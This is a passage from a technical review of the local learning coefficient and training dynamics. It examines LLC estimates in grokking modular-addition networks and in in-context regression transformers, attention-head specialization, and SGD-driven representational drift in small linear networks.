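The final estimate grows linearly with $p$ and $K$, which they present as support for the generalizing formula. But $pK/2$ is also linear in both, so this growth doesn't distinguish the two formulas. The estimate's absolute value can't distinguish them either, because it changed by orders of magnitude for a single trained network when Cullen and colleagues varied only $\gamma$ and the sampler's step size.

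The comparison is also uneven. The memorizing value is low because it includes only 53 of the 158 directions per unit, whereas the sampler disturbs both layers at every checkpoint. If the memorizing network's first layer can vary too, each of its active units can contribute as much to the value as a unit in the generalizing network. Which network has the higher value then depends on which has more active units. The frozen-layer theorem also assumes that the network fits the whole data set, but a network that has only memorized gets most of the test pairs wrong.

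Even 80,896 is too high for this task. The whole addition table has 2,809 × 53 = 148,877 output values, so at most that many independent directions can change them, and the coefficient can be at most half that number, about 74,400. The general formula gives a higher value because it assumes that the inputs can distinguish every quadratic function. These inputs can't, because they never contain two different first numbers at once.

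The estimate did fall, but the theory explains the fall only if the network uses far fewer of its units once it generalizes. Counting the active units before and after the fall would test this directly.

### A falling estimate with a constant exact LLC

The formulas above concern the population loss, but the sampler uses the training loss, to which the earlier argument about perfect fits applies. About 1,120 training pairs with 53 outputs each give some 59,500 errors, fewer than the network's 162,816 weights. If small changes to the weights can adjust all the errors independently, the exact LLC at a perfect fit is half the number of errors, just under 30,000, for both memorizing and generalizing solutions.

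The network could lose the ability to adjust every error independently if enough units stopped contributing to its output. On these inputs each unit supplies at most 157 independent directions, one fewer than in the general formula, because adding a constant to its weights for $a$ and subtracting the same constant from its weights for $b$ has no effect. Fewer than about 380 units therefore can't adjust all 59,500 errors independently. But as in the 2×2 example, weight decay shrinks weights toward zero without making them exactly zero. The exact LLC of the training loss could stay near 30,000 throughout training while thousands of curvatures dropped below 1/6 and the estimate fell.

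An experiment with polynomials appears to show the same gap between estimated and exact values. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials to data on an interval and estimated the LLC. The estimates were below half the number of coefficients, and narrower intervals gave lower ones. A likely explanation is that high powers are tiny on a short interval around zero. Between −0.5 and 0.5, $x^{20}$ never exceeds one millionth, so its coefficient barely affects the loss and adds little to the estimate. Lakkapragada instead suggests that different polynomials can agree on a short interval, which would make the model degenerate, but two different polynomials can't agree at every point of an interval, however short.

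### Earlier measurements

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, made the first such estimates for this task at a hackathon. In fully trained networks that generalized, the estimate was close to $8p$, twice the $4p$ they had predicted for the smallest solution. They suggest that the networks needed at least two circuits at once. In networks trained on random tables, which a network can only memorize, the estimate grew roughly with $p^2$. Up to $p=25$ it matched the number of memorized examples, $0.8p^2$, apart from a constant offset, but the fit worsened for larger tables.

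At $p=25$ the two trends give LLCs of about 200 for generalization and 500 for memorization, which is the order Cullen and colleagues expect. But the trends come from separate networks trained on different data. They show that networks storing a random table have a higher LLC than networks storing an addition table, but not which of two solutions to the same addition data has the lower LLC.

The studies also disagree about how much the estimate grows with network size. Panickssery and Vaintrob found only slightly higher estimates in larger networks, while Cullen and colleagues found that estimates grew in proportion to width. At $p=53$, networks with four to seven circuits had estimates within about 10% of each other. The two studies used different architectures and sampler settings, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

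Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated the LLC during training. To reduce the error from checkpoints that aren't at a minimum, they stopped the sampler from moving along the loss gradient. The estimate then closely followed the test loss, although they call the method ad hoc and note that it is sensitive to its settings. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of their post objected that the curve did not show when generalization began, and that the falling training loss could explain its shape. That objection applies to any curve measured while the training loss is still falling, including the first part of Cullen and colleagues' curve.

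Lakkapragada tested whether the free energy, which combines the training loss with the LLC, predicts how long grokking takes. The idea comes from the Arrhenius law for the speed of chemical reactions. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. For each of these 168, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after grokking and compared the change in free energy with the logarithm of the delay. The fitted line had a negative slope but explained little of the variation.

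Lakkapragada calls this consistent with the hypothesis, but the formula as printed predicts a positive slope if the temperature is positive. The analogy to the Arrhenius law is also loose, because the law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, whereas the experiment measured the difference between the states themselves. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier as future work. Leaving out the 332 networks that did not grok also excludes any that would have grokked with longer training.

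In a side experiment on a sine wave, Lakkapragada found the opposite order. A wide ReLU network that memorized had a lower estimated LLC than a linear model that generalized using sines and cosines. The two models had different architectures, so this doesn't contradict the results within one architecture. It fits Lau and colleagues' lookup-table example, in which the less general function had the lower LLC.

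### Does SGD noise or weight decay lower the estimate?

Cullen and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions, SGD with a constant step size behaves like Langevin sampling from a version of the posterior. They use this result to connect the Bayesian preference for a low LLC with training.

One condition, that the noise varies slowly from place to place, fails near a perfect fit. With squared error, each example's gradient is proportional to its error, so the noise nearly vanishes where the training error does. The approximation is therefore least reliable at the stage of training it is meant to explain. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior has not been fully linked to SGD, and call their account of the training path an interpretation.

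Their main evidence about the path comes from varying the learning rate. They measured the severity of grokking as the average gap between training and test accuracy over the run, counting only runs that ended with at least 95% test accuracy. Higher learning rates reduced the severity and lowered the peak LLC estimate. Cullen and colleagues suggest that larger steps steer training away from regions with a high LLC. But a higher learning rate increases the noise and speeds up both ordinary gradient descent and weight decay. In Kim's formula, the delay from weight decay alone is inversely proportional to the learning rate.

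Weight decay could also explain why the estimate falls while the trace rises, if it concentrates the same output in fewer units. Suppose identical units each compute $vw^2$, and their outputs must sum to 1 on a single training example. The smallest possible sum of squared weights is 3.78 with eight units and 1.89 with one, so weight decay favors the single unit. Yet the Hessian trace at these smallest-norm solutions is higher for one unit (9.5) than for eight (4.8). In a network with many examples, having fewer active units would also reduce the number of directions that affect the outputs.

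Whether weight decay was strong enough to do this depends on the optimizer. For a typical run, Cullen and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.00001 and 100,000 epochs, or about 900,000 steps. Under plain SGD, weight decay would shrink a weight in a flat direction by only about 0.1% over the whole run, far too little to remove a unit. Adam could shrink the weight much more if the penalty is part of the loss. It divides each gradient by its recent size, so even a tiny penalty can produce steps of ordinary size once the training gradient is small.

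Modular addition networks can also generalize without one or both of these influences. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied grokked with weight decay but without SGD noise. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports grokking in two-layer networks, including ones with squared units, under full-batch gradient descent with no explicit regularization, so the gradient of the remaining training error can be enough to produce generalization. Regularization and adaptive optimizers made the networks grok sooner and with less training data. That work predates the LLC estimator, so it is unknown whether the estimate would fall in those networks.

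An ablation could separate these causes. Starting from a checkpoint where both accuracies have levelled off but the estimate is still falling, it would continue training with either small batches or the full training set, each with and without weight decay. All four runs would use the same learning rate, number of steps and sampler settings, and the LLC estimate would use the training loss without the weight decay penalty. If SGD noise is responsible, the estimate should keep falling only in the small-batch runs, and faster with smaller batches. If weight decay is responsible, it should fall only in the runs with decay. If it falls in all four, the remaining training error is probably responsible, and plotting the estimates against training loss would show whether they still fall at matched loss. Repeating the estimates with a smaller $\gamma$ would help to show whether directions have become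 flat or have only dropped below the sampler's threshold.

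## An in-context regression transformer that simplifies while its loss barely moves

The modular addition networks trained repeatedly on the same table of sums. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the LLC estimate in a transformer that received new data at every step and had no weight decay. The estimate rose by about 170 over the first 40,000 steps. It then fell by 56 over the next 280,000, while the loss improved by only a few percent.

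Each input is a series of eight examples of an unknown linear function. A fresh vector $t$ of four random numbers defines the function for each series, and the examples follow

$$y_k = t\cdot x_k + \text{noise of variance } 0.125,$$

where each $x_k$ also has four random entries. All entries of $t$ and $x_k$ come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The transformer predicts each $y_k$ from $x_k$ and the pairs before it. Since $t$ changes with every series, the network can't store it in its weights and has to infer it from the examples, an ability called in-context learning. The loss is the squared error averaged over the eight predictions.

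The transformer has two layers and 51,717 weights. It trained for 500,000 steps on 256 new series per step, so it had no fixed training set to memorize, and training loss and test loss both estimate the population loss. Hoogland and colleagues divided the run into stages wherever the LLC estimate briefly levelled off:

| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC estimate | Change in behavior |
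|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | learns to predict about zero every time |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | stays fragile on large inputs |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | none found |

Zero is the best prediction for a network that ignores the examples, because $t$ is zero on average.

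### What collapses

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which has 64 entries, or dimensions, in this network. At the end, a normalization step shifts and rescales the 64 numbers to have mean zero and variance one, then multiplies each by its own learned weight $g_i$. The unembedding, a linear step, multiplies each result by a further weight $u_i$ and adds them up. Apart from constants, the prediction is

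$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{64} u_i\,g_i\,z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the rescaled activity in dimension $i$.

During LR3 and LR4, a large fraction of the normalization weights $g_i$ and many of the unembedding weights $u_i$ went to zero. By then the network's prediction depended on only a handful of the 64 dimensions. In LR4 the collapse spread to earlier normalization steps, especially the one before the first attention layer. Weights in the intermediate steps also shrank but stayed further from zero.

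Other parts of the network had begun to simplify before the estimate started to fall. Late in LR2, the matrix that maps inputs and targets into the residual stream had one of its five singular values shrink toward zero, so both occupied nearly the same four-dimensional space. Several attention heads settled on patterns that did not depend on the input, such as always attending to the previous token.

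The network's function changed too. Hoogland and colleagues tested the network on series whose inputs had a larger variance than in training. Above about three times the usual variance, in-context learning got worse during LR3 and LR4, even as the loss on ordinary series kept improving. This hardly affects the ordinary loss, because only about 2% of training inputs are as long as a typical input at three times the variance, and a series of eight such inputs practically never occurs. The decline was specific to large inputs, since performance on unusually large vectors $t$ continued to improve.

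Hoogland and colleagues attribute the collapse to an implicit bias of the optimizer or the architecture. Weight decay can't have driven it by minimizing the norm, because the run used neither weight decay nor dropout. SGD noise is a plausible source of the bias, since the noisy targets always leave errors to correct.

The learning rate may also matter. It rose steadily until the middle of training, at step 250,000, and then fell. It was therefore rising during LR3 and most of LR4, and falling during LR5, when the LLC estimate slowly rose again. Lau and colleagues found lower LLC estimates at higher learning rates in image classifiers, so the schedule could account for part of the pattern. A run with a constant learning rate would test this.

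### Why insensitive weights should lower the LLC

Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall in the estimate, because many of the weights no longer affect the output. A small calculation, not taken from their paper, shows where the decrease would come from.

Suppose that $k$ upstream weights $a_1,\dots,a_k$ write the signal $a\cdot h$ into one dimension of the residual stream, where the entries of $h$ are independent with variance one, and the readout multiplies this signal by $v$. When $v$ is nonzero, changing any of the $k$ weights changes the output, so they contribute up to $k/2$ to the LLC. They contribute less if other dimensions carry the same signal, because the weights can then compensate for one another. When $v$ is zero, all $k$ weights can change without affecting the output. Near such a point, the dimension adds $v^2\|a\|^2$ to the loss, which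 contributes only 1/2 to the LLC as long as $a$ isn't zero.

In the transformer, $v$ is the product $u_ig_i$. Near the point where both factors are zero, the loss grows as $u_i^2g_i^2$, which also has an LLC of 1/2. So the readout weights don't lower the LLC by collapsing together, and the reduction has to come from the weights that write into the abandoned dimensions.

The paper estimates the drop in LLC from a collapse as half the number of weights that the collapse makes irrelevant. This can overestimate the drop. In the 2×2 network $BA$, setting $A$ to zero makes all four entries of $B$ irrelevant, which by this count should lower the LLC by 2. But the LLC at $A=0$ with $B$ invertible is 2, the same as at an ordinary solution with both matrices invertible, because the loss now fixes all four entries of $A$.

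Hoogland and colleagues are cautious about the conjecture, which strictly requires the weights to reach exactly zero in the limit of unlimited data. They don't know how much of the fall the collapse accounts for, and they don't claim to have shown that either causes the other.

The LLC estimate can fall under weaker conditions. With the paper's sampler settings, $n\beta=66.7$ and $\gamma=13.3$, its threshold is a curvature of 0.2. In the calculation above, the curvature in the direction of each upstream weight is $2v^2$, which is below 0.2 when $v$ is under about 0.32. So if the readout weights become small without reaching zero, many upstream weights can drop out of the estimate while the exact LLC stays the same.

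The exact LLC can change during training on this task. In modular addition, a perfect fit to a small training set could fix its value. Here the sampler used about a million series with eight predictions each, which is far more predictions than the network has weights, and the noise makes a perfect fit impossible.

### How constant is the loss?

Always predicting zero gives an average squared error of $4+0.125=4.125$, so the loss should have been near 4.1 at the end of LR1 and near 1.9 at the end of LR2. The drops of 0.07 and 0.05 are about 4% and 3% of the remaining loss.

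But much of that remainder was unavoidable. After $j$ examples, with $j<4$, the series carries no information about $t$ in the other $4-j$ directions. No predictor can have an expected error below $4-j+0.125$ at that point, or below 0.125 later in the series. Averaged over the eight predictions, this gives a floor of

$$\frac{4+3+2+1+0+0+0+0}{8}+0.125 = 1.375.$$

At the end of LR2, the loss was only about 0.54 above the floor, and LR3 and LR4 together removed 0.12 of that, or more than a fifth. The transformer was still getting noticeably better at the task, even though the curve looks flat next to the steep drop of LR2.

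The free energy, roughly $n$ times the loss plus $\log n$ times the LLC, gives another yardstick. To convert the squared error to the negative log probability it uses, suppose that the transformer's output stands for a normal distribution with the true noise variance. The negative log probability of a target is then

$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\times0.125}+\text{constant} = 4(y-\hat y)^2+\text{constant}.$$

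The eight predictions in a series aren't independent, so each series counts as one example with a single prediction at a random position. An illustrative sample size is $n=2^{20}$, or about 1.05 million, the number of series in the data set used to estimate the LLC. The natural logarithm of $n$ is about 13.9.

| Stage | Change in the loss term | Change in the LLC term | Fall in squared error that would match the LLC term |
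|---|---|---|---|
| LR3 | −294,000 | −171 | 0.00004 |
| LR4 | −210,000 | −611 | 0.00015 |

The LLC term would dominate in LR4 only if the squared error changed by less than 0.00015, but it changed by over 300 times that amount. Hoogland and colleagues treat the squared error as the negative log probability, which corresponds to a noise variance of ½. This makes both limits four times larger but barely affects the comparison. The LLC term matters more in a smaller sample, but in LR4 the two terms are equal only at about 1,600 examples, and the transformer had already trained on 32 million series when that stage began.

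The loss is not constant by the standard of the free energy. Both terms fall in LR3 and LR4, and the drop in the loss term alone would be enough to make a Bayesian learner prefer the later weights. The simplification could therefore be a by-product of ordinary improvement on the task. Showing that training favors degenerate weights independently of their loss would require a stage in which the loss stayed constant to about four decimal places, or an experiment that separated the simplification from the drop in loss.

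Hoogland and colleagues also find the stages in which the LLC falls hard to square with the usual Bayesian account. In that account, a learner starts with a simple, inaccurate solution and moves to a more complex, accurate one as data accumulate, so the LLC rises. A Bayesian learner also should not settle first on the more complex of two equally good solutions and simplify later. Hoogland and colleagues leave a theory of the falling stages as an open problem.

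### Curvature, repeated runs and a language model

The Hessian trace and the largest curvature did not always move with the LLC estimate. All three rose early in LR2, but the two curvature measures began to fall around step 20,000, while the LLC estimate was still rising. All three fell early in LR3. From about step 120,000 the curvature measures rose again, although the LLC estimate kept falling through LR4. Cullen and colleagues also saw curvature rise while the LLC estimate fell late in modular addition, and curvature becoming concentrated in fewer directions could explain it here too.

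The curvature measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. This comparison favors the LLC estimate, because plateaus in that estimate define the boundaries. Two of the four, at the ends of LR1 and LR2, are also clearly visible in the loss curve. The LLC estimate is most useful for dividing the long, nearly level stretch after step 40,000.

The falls are reproducible. Five runs with different initial weights and data orders all went through the same five stages, with little variation. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the sampling on the same checkpoints, the estimates had an average standard deviation of 4.2. The fall of 44.1 in LR4 is about ten times that, and the fall of 12.3 in LR3 is about three times.

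Their other case is a weaker example of change at nearly constant loss. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights on about 5 billion tokens and again found five stages. In the third, from step 6,500 to step 8,500, the LLC estimate fell by 1.57 and the loss fell by 0.18 per token. That drop in loss is substantial, while the fall in the estimate is far smaller than its rises of 26.4 and 22.5 in the first two stages. During the third stage, some first-layer heads began attending to the previous token, a step toward the circuit that later lets the model continue repeated phrases. The stage appeared in all five of their language-model runs, but they could not explain why the estimate fell and suggested only that interaction between heads may be involved.

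### The refined LLC for single heads

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied the internals of the same kind of language model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. Their weight-refined LLC applies the usual definition to one component, such as an attention head, so the sampler perturbs only that component's weights and holds the rest fixed. A data-refined LLC lets all the weights vary but measures the loss on a chosen kind of text. The two refinements can be combined.

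The gain is easy to work out for the 2×2 network, where the ordinary LLC could not tell which layer erased the input:

| Weights | LLC of the whole network | LLC of $A$ with $B$ fixed | LLC of $B$ with $A$ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A=0$, $B$ invertible | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $A$ invertible, $B=0$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| both of rank one, $BA=0$ | 3/2 | 1 | 1 |

The refined values differ between the first two rows, which describe different mechanisms for the same function. They still don't change under rescaling or rotation of the hidden layer, because these only change the coordinates within each matrix. They also don't add up to the LLC of the whole network, as the last row shows.

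In the language model, the heads' refined estimates followed similar curves at first, then diverged. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by shape alone, and the groups matched their separate classification of the heads by function. In the second layer, heads that stored many common word patterns ended with higher estimates than heads that followed a simple rule, such as copying what came after the last occurrence of a word.

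This may help explain the dip in the third stage. To isolate simple word patterns, Wang and colleagues measured the loss on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict little else. During the third stage, estimates on this text began to fall for the pattern-storing heads in the first layer and to rise for heads in the second. The researchers infer that the first-layer heads were losing simple patterns as they began to support the second layer.

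Interventions support this for at least one head. Late in training, replacing the head's output with its average mainly harmed the prediction of closing brackets and similar pairs, but at step 8,500 it harmed the prediction of a different set of patterns. An estimate for the whole model could easily fail to show such a handover, because a fall in one layer offsets a rise in the other, just as opposite changes in per-token loss cancel in the average. But nobody has shown that this handover produced the dip of 1.57, and the loss was falling throughout.

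### A general solution that comes and goes

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used a version of the regression task in which the vector $t$ for each series comes from a fixed list of $M$ vectors. A transformer can solve this task by ridge regression, a general method that fits any linear function while favoring small coefficients. Or it can memorize the list and work out which entries fit the examples. The second method has a lower loss on the training distribution but fails on new vectors.

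Transformers with 2.65 million weights ended near the memorizing solution for $M$ up to 128 and near ridge regression for $M$ of 362 or more. For $M$ from 16 to 128, they first approached ridge regression, a general solution, and then moved toward the specialized memorizing one, which is the reverse of grokking. Their loss on new vectors therefore fell and later rose.

Carroll and colleagues explain the sequence by the free energy. If the memorizing solution has a loss lower by $\Delta L$ and an LLC higher by $\Delta\lambda$, a Bayesian learner prefers it only once

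$$\frac{\log n}{n} < \frac{\Delta L}{\Delta\lambda}.$$

With invented values of $\Delta L=0.01$ and $\Delta\lambda=20$, the switch comes at about 20,000 examples. Estimates from finished transformers fit the idea. The LLC estimate for the memorizing networks rose with $M$ and passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the list size where the detour through ridge regression first appeared. But it stopped rising above $M=32$, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. This may mean that those networks had learned their lists incompletely.

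This tradeoff explains increases in the LLC, but Carroll and colleagues say it does not explain transitions that lower the LLC. In their own transformers, the estimated LLC also fell late in training in every run, whatever the value of $M$. Their sampler's threshold was a curvature of about 0.0003, some 600 times lower than in the smaller transformer, so the late decline does not depend on a coarse threshold. They say the decline may be the same collapse of weights, but they did not examine the weights.

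The decline also makes the competition between the two solutions harder to observe. For some of the smaller lists in the intermediate range, the estimate spiked as the network switched from ridge regression to memorization. For longer lists, the switch happened near or during the general decline, and the spike was small or absent. The estimate is a single number for the whole network, so it can't separate a rise caused by memorization from a simultaneous fall caused by the collapse.

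The collapse might affect which solution a transformer ends up with. The free-energy formula predicts that memorization should eventually replace ridge regression for every finite list, but transformers with long lists never switched. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations, including too little capacity, too little training, and weights that lose their ability to change. The collapse might contribute to the last of these, because a network whose normalization weights have collapsed may be less able to learn anything new. Networks stop switching at very roughly the list size where the switch would fall within the decline.

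## Noise in stochastic gradient descent: random and directed drift of hidden representations

SGD noise may have caused the collapse in the in-context regression transformer, but that network was also still improving at its task. A small linear network lets us study the effect of noise separately from that of learning, because its hidden representation keeps rotating after the loss has stopped improving. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) calculated the speed of this rotation in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*. Neuroscientists call changes in neural activity over time "representational drift" when performance stays stable, and the term applies here too.

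The network multiplies $n$ inputs $x$ by a matrix $U$ to get $p\ge n$ hidden activities, then multiplies those by a matrix $W$ to reproduce the input. Each training step uses one new random input and the loss

$$\tfrac12\|x-WUx\|^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\bigl(\|U\|^2+\|W\|^2\bigr).$$

In this section $\gamma$ is the strength of the weight penalty, not the localization strength of the LLC sampler. If the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, all the best solutions satisfy

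$$U=W^{\mathsf T},\qquad WW^{\mathsf T}=(1-\gamma)I.$$

The output is then $(1-\gamma)x$, a slightly shrunken copy of the input. These solutions differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer. The penalty rules out the rescalings described in the opening section, because they change the sum of squared weights.

### How the kicks become a random walk

At a solution, the gradient averaged over all inputs is zero. A single input still leaves an error of $\gamma x$, so each step moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\eta\gamma$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov show that a step from an exact solution is perpendicular to the solution set.

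When the weights leave the set, the average gradient pulls them back. With $\eta=0.005$ and $\gamma=0.04$, a deviation decays in about 100 steps, but new inputs keep causing new deviations. For Gaussian inputs, the weights fluctuate around the set with variance $\eta\gamma^2$ in each of $n(n+1)/2$ directions.

The hovering weights do move slightly sideways. The calculation is shortest with as many hidden units as inputs, in coordinates where both matrices equal $\sqrt{1-\gamma}\,I$ at the nearest solution. Let a small symmetric matrix $E$ describe the current deviation, so that both matrices are $\sqrt{1-\gamma}\,I+E$. To first order in $E$, a training step on the input $x$ turns the hidden layer by

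$$\Omega=-\frac{\eta\gamma}{2\sqrt{1-\gamma}}\,\bigl(E\,xx^{\mathsf T}-xx^{\mathsf T}E\bigr),$$

where each entry off the diagonal is an angle in radians between two directions of the representation.

The turn is zero when $E=0$, so the weights have to leave the set before they can move along it. The average of $xx^{\mathsf T}$ over inputs is the identity matrix, which makes the bracket zero on average, so no direction of turning is favored. The rotated network has the same expected loss, so training doesn't tend to reverse a turn, and the small turns add up to a random walk.

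The rate follows from squaring $\Omega$ and averaging over the deviations and inputs. The factor in front contributes $\eta^2\gamma^2$ and the variance of $E$ contributes $\eta\gamma^2$, which gives $\eta^3\gamma^4$. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov define the drift rate $D$ as half the mean squared angle per step. Summed over the $n-1$ directions in which one input's representation can turn, it is

$$D=\frac{\eta^3\gamma^4(n-1)(n+2)}{16(1-\gamma)}.$$

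For 10 inputs, with $\eta=0.005$ and $\gamma=0.04$, $D$ is about $2\times10^{-12}$ per step. The mean squared angle after $t$ steps is $2Dt$, so it takes about $2\times10^{11}$ steps to reach one radian squared. This drift would be too slow to notice in most training runs. But a learning rate ten times higher makes it a thousand times faster, and doubling the penalty makes it about 17 times faster, as long as the steps remain small enough for the approximation to hold.

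The loss isn't exactly constant, because gradient noise keeps the weights slightly off the solution set. At these settings, the expected loss including the penalty is 0.392 on the set, and the noise-driven deviations add about 0.0004. This excess doesn't grow as the representation turns.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov tested the theory by starting more than 10,000 copies of a network from the same solution and training each on different random inputs. They measured how fast the mean squared angle across the copies grew, which does not require waiting for a large turn. The measured rates closely matched the predictions.

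### Which inputs drift, and where the noise comes from

They also studied training in which one fixed input appears with probability $\alpha$ and the rest are Gaussian. The frequent input's representation drifts more slowly than the others. With many input dimensions and $\alpha=0.5$, their formulas give it 3.7 times the drift rate found with purely Gaussian inputs, and give the others 8 times the Gaussian rate.

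Both rates rise because the other directions now have a variance of only $1-\alpha$. The penalty shrinks the output in those directions by a fraction $\gamma/(1-\alpha)$, so the errors there are larger and create more noise. The frequent input's representation also fluctuates less in length. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov suggest that the gradient tends to preserve the representations of more frequent inputs. The result agrees with recordings from the piriform cortex, a brain region that processes smells, where responses to familiar odors drift more slowly.

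In this model the weight penalty is the only source of error at a solution. If $\gamma$ were zero, the network would fit every input perfectly and the drift would stop. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, found another source, which is input that the network has learned to ignore. An autoencoder with $p<n$ hidden units can keep only $p$ directions of its input and has to discard the rest. If the inputs have variance one in the directions it keeps and a small variance $v$ in the others, the drift rate is approximately

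$$D\approx\frac{\eta^3v^2(p-1)(n-p)}{32}.$$

This formula contains no weight penalty. With 10 inputs, 5 hidden units, $v=0.1$ and $\eta=0.005$, the rate is about 350 times that of the earlier example. Pashakhanloo found the same dependence on ignored input in three other linear networks. Two of them replace gradient descent with rules based on Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. For one of these rules, he showed that a single input disturbs a learned solution only if it has both a relevant and an irrelevant part. An input with only an irrelevant part produces no hidden activity, so it causes no update.

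The formula has one factor that grows with the width of the hidden layer, because a wider layer has more directions in which to turn, and one that shrinks, because a wider layer discards less of the input. Pashakhanloo tested this on images of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, reduced to 20 numbers each. As he widened the autoencoder's hidden layer, the drift rate rose to a maximum and then fell to zero at a width of 20, where the network no longer had to discard any of the input. In another autoencoder with two hidden units, trained on the full images, the representations of ten digits visibly rotated between steps 16,000 and 100,000, so drift can matter within an ordinary number of training steps.

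Noise that experimenters add directly to the weights has a component along the solution set from the start, so the drift doesn't depend on the weights first moving off the set. In Pashakhanloo's model, strong noise of this kind made the drift rate rise steadily with the width of the layer, and the rate did not fall at larger widths. Du, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the gradient in image classifiers in *Drift to Remember* (2024), and saw the representations of one image class move between the 50th and 100th epochs while performance stayed steady. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* (2022) compared several kinds of noise in convolutional networks with recordings from mouse visual cortex. Dropout of whole units most closely matched the geometry of the drift in the recordings, in which the most active neurons tended to become less active.

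### Why the LLC cannot register the rotation

With 10 inputs and 20 hidden units, the linear autoencoder has 400 weights, and its solution set has 145 dimensions. The loss with the penalty curves upward in the other 255 directions, so the LLC is exactly 127.5 at every solution. Since a rotation is a symmetry of the loss, it can't change this number.

A rotation doesn't change the expected LLC estimate either, which is a stronger result. The rescaling example in the LLC section changed the estimate because it changed the curvatures. Let $R$ be the change to the full set of weights that rotates the hidden layer. Then

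$$L(Rw)=L(w)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|Rw-Rw^*\|=\|w-w^*\|.$$

The sampler's probabilities depend only on the loss and the distance from the starting weights, so its distribution around $Rw^*$ is a rotated copy of its distribution around $w^*$, with the same average loss. This holds for any localization strength, whether or not the loss includes the penalty.

Even an imperfect sampler gives the same estimate on average at $w^*$ and $Rw^*$. The gradient rotates with the weights, and Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every rotated set of coordinates, so each SGLD step from $Rw^*$ corresponds to an equally likely step from $w^*$. Single runs would differ only by chance. A sampler that sets a separate step size for each weight could break this correspondence, but the resulting change in the estimate would be sampler error. The rotation also leaves the Hessian trace unchanged, because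 it preserves every curvature.

### Is a rotation a change of mechanism?

Suppose one hidden unit carries the first input and another carries the second. After a quarter turn, the units have exchanged roles, up to a sign. Deleting the first unit erased the first input from the output before the turn, but erases the second input afterward. The mechanism has therefore changed according to the deletion test in the opening section. But deleting the direction of hidden activity that carries the first input, wherever it lies, gives the same result before and after the turn.

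In a linear layer with a squared penalty, neither the computation nor the loss singles out individual units, so the rotation seems better described as a change of coordinates. It can still mislead an observer who fits a readout to the first unit's activity. The readout would initially track the first input, but after a quarter turn it would no longer track it at all, even though the network's outputs never changed.

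The answer is less clear in a nonlinear layer, where the activation function acts on each unit separately. Pashakhanloo trained a nonlinear network to report a position on a ring from eight inputs, six of which were irrelevant noise. Each hidden unit came to respond to its own part of the ring. Between 1.25 million and 5 million steps, the units changed which parts they responded to, while the similarities between the representations of different positions stayed stable. The network still covered the ring with local responses, so its overall method had not changed, but an earlier description of what each unit does would have been out of date.

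Random drift need not preserve these similarities. *Stability through plasticity* models drift directly as random movement of the weights in directions that do not affect the readout's output. In this model, drift alone reproduces several effects that researchers usually attribute to learning, including representations that become less alike over time.

### When the noise acquires a direction

The linear autoencoder's weights drift at random because its loss has the same shape around every solution. If the shape varies from one solution to another, noise can push the weights in a consistent direction.

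Think of the solution set as the floor of a valley. Let $t$ be the position along the floor and $x$ the displacement across it, with loss $\tfrac12h(t)x^2$. On the floor, where $x=0$, the loss has no slope along the valley. At a displacement $x$ it has the slope $\tfrac12h'(t)x^2$. Kicks to the left and right have the same effect, because $x$ appears squared, so the average slope is

$$\tfrac12\,h'(t)\,\mathrm{Var}(x).$$

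Gradient descent moves down this slope, toward places where $h$ is smaller and the valley is wider. In the autoencoder, $h'(t)=0$, so there is no such directed drift.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied the push that results from label noise, meaning a fresh random error added to the target at every step. It keeps kicking the weights even when the network fits the true targets perfectly, whereas ordinary SGD would stop. For squared error, they proved that a perfect fit attracts the weights only if it is a local minimum of the following quantity among all perfect fits:

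$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\nabla_w f(x_i,w)\|^2.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $f$ is the network's output. At a perfect fit, this quantity is proportional to the Hessian trace. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, extended the analysis to other kinds of noise and to the full time over which the weights travel, which is on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps. Their results explain why different noise favors different solutions:

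| Noise | Variance across the valley | Average push along it | Quantity that the push lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the labels | the same for every curvature $h$ | proportional to $h'$ | sum of the curvatures |
| Equal in every weight | proportional to $1/h$ | proportional to $h'/h$ | sum of the logarithms of the nonzero curvatures |

Label noise moves the weights more in steep directions, but the loss also pulls them back harder there, so the weights spread equally far in steep and shallow directions. Noise that is equally strong in every direction spreads the weights farther in shallow directions, which creates a strong push to make nearly flat directions even flatter. This kind of noise also adds a random walk along the valley.

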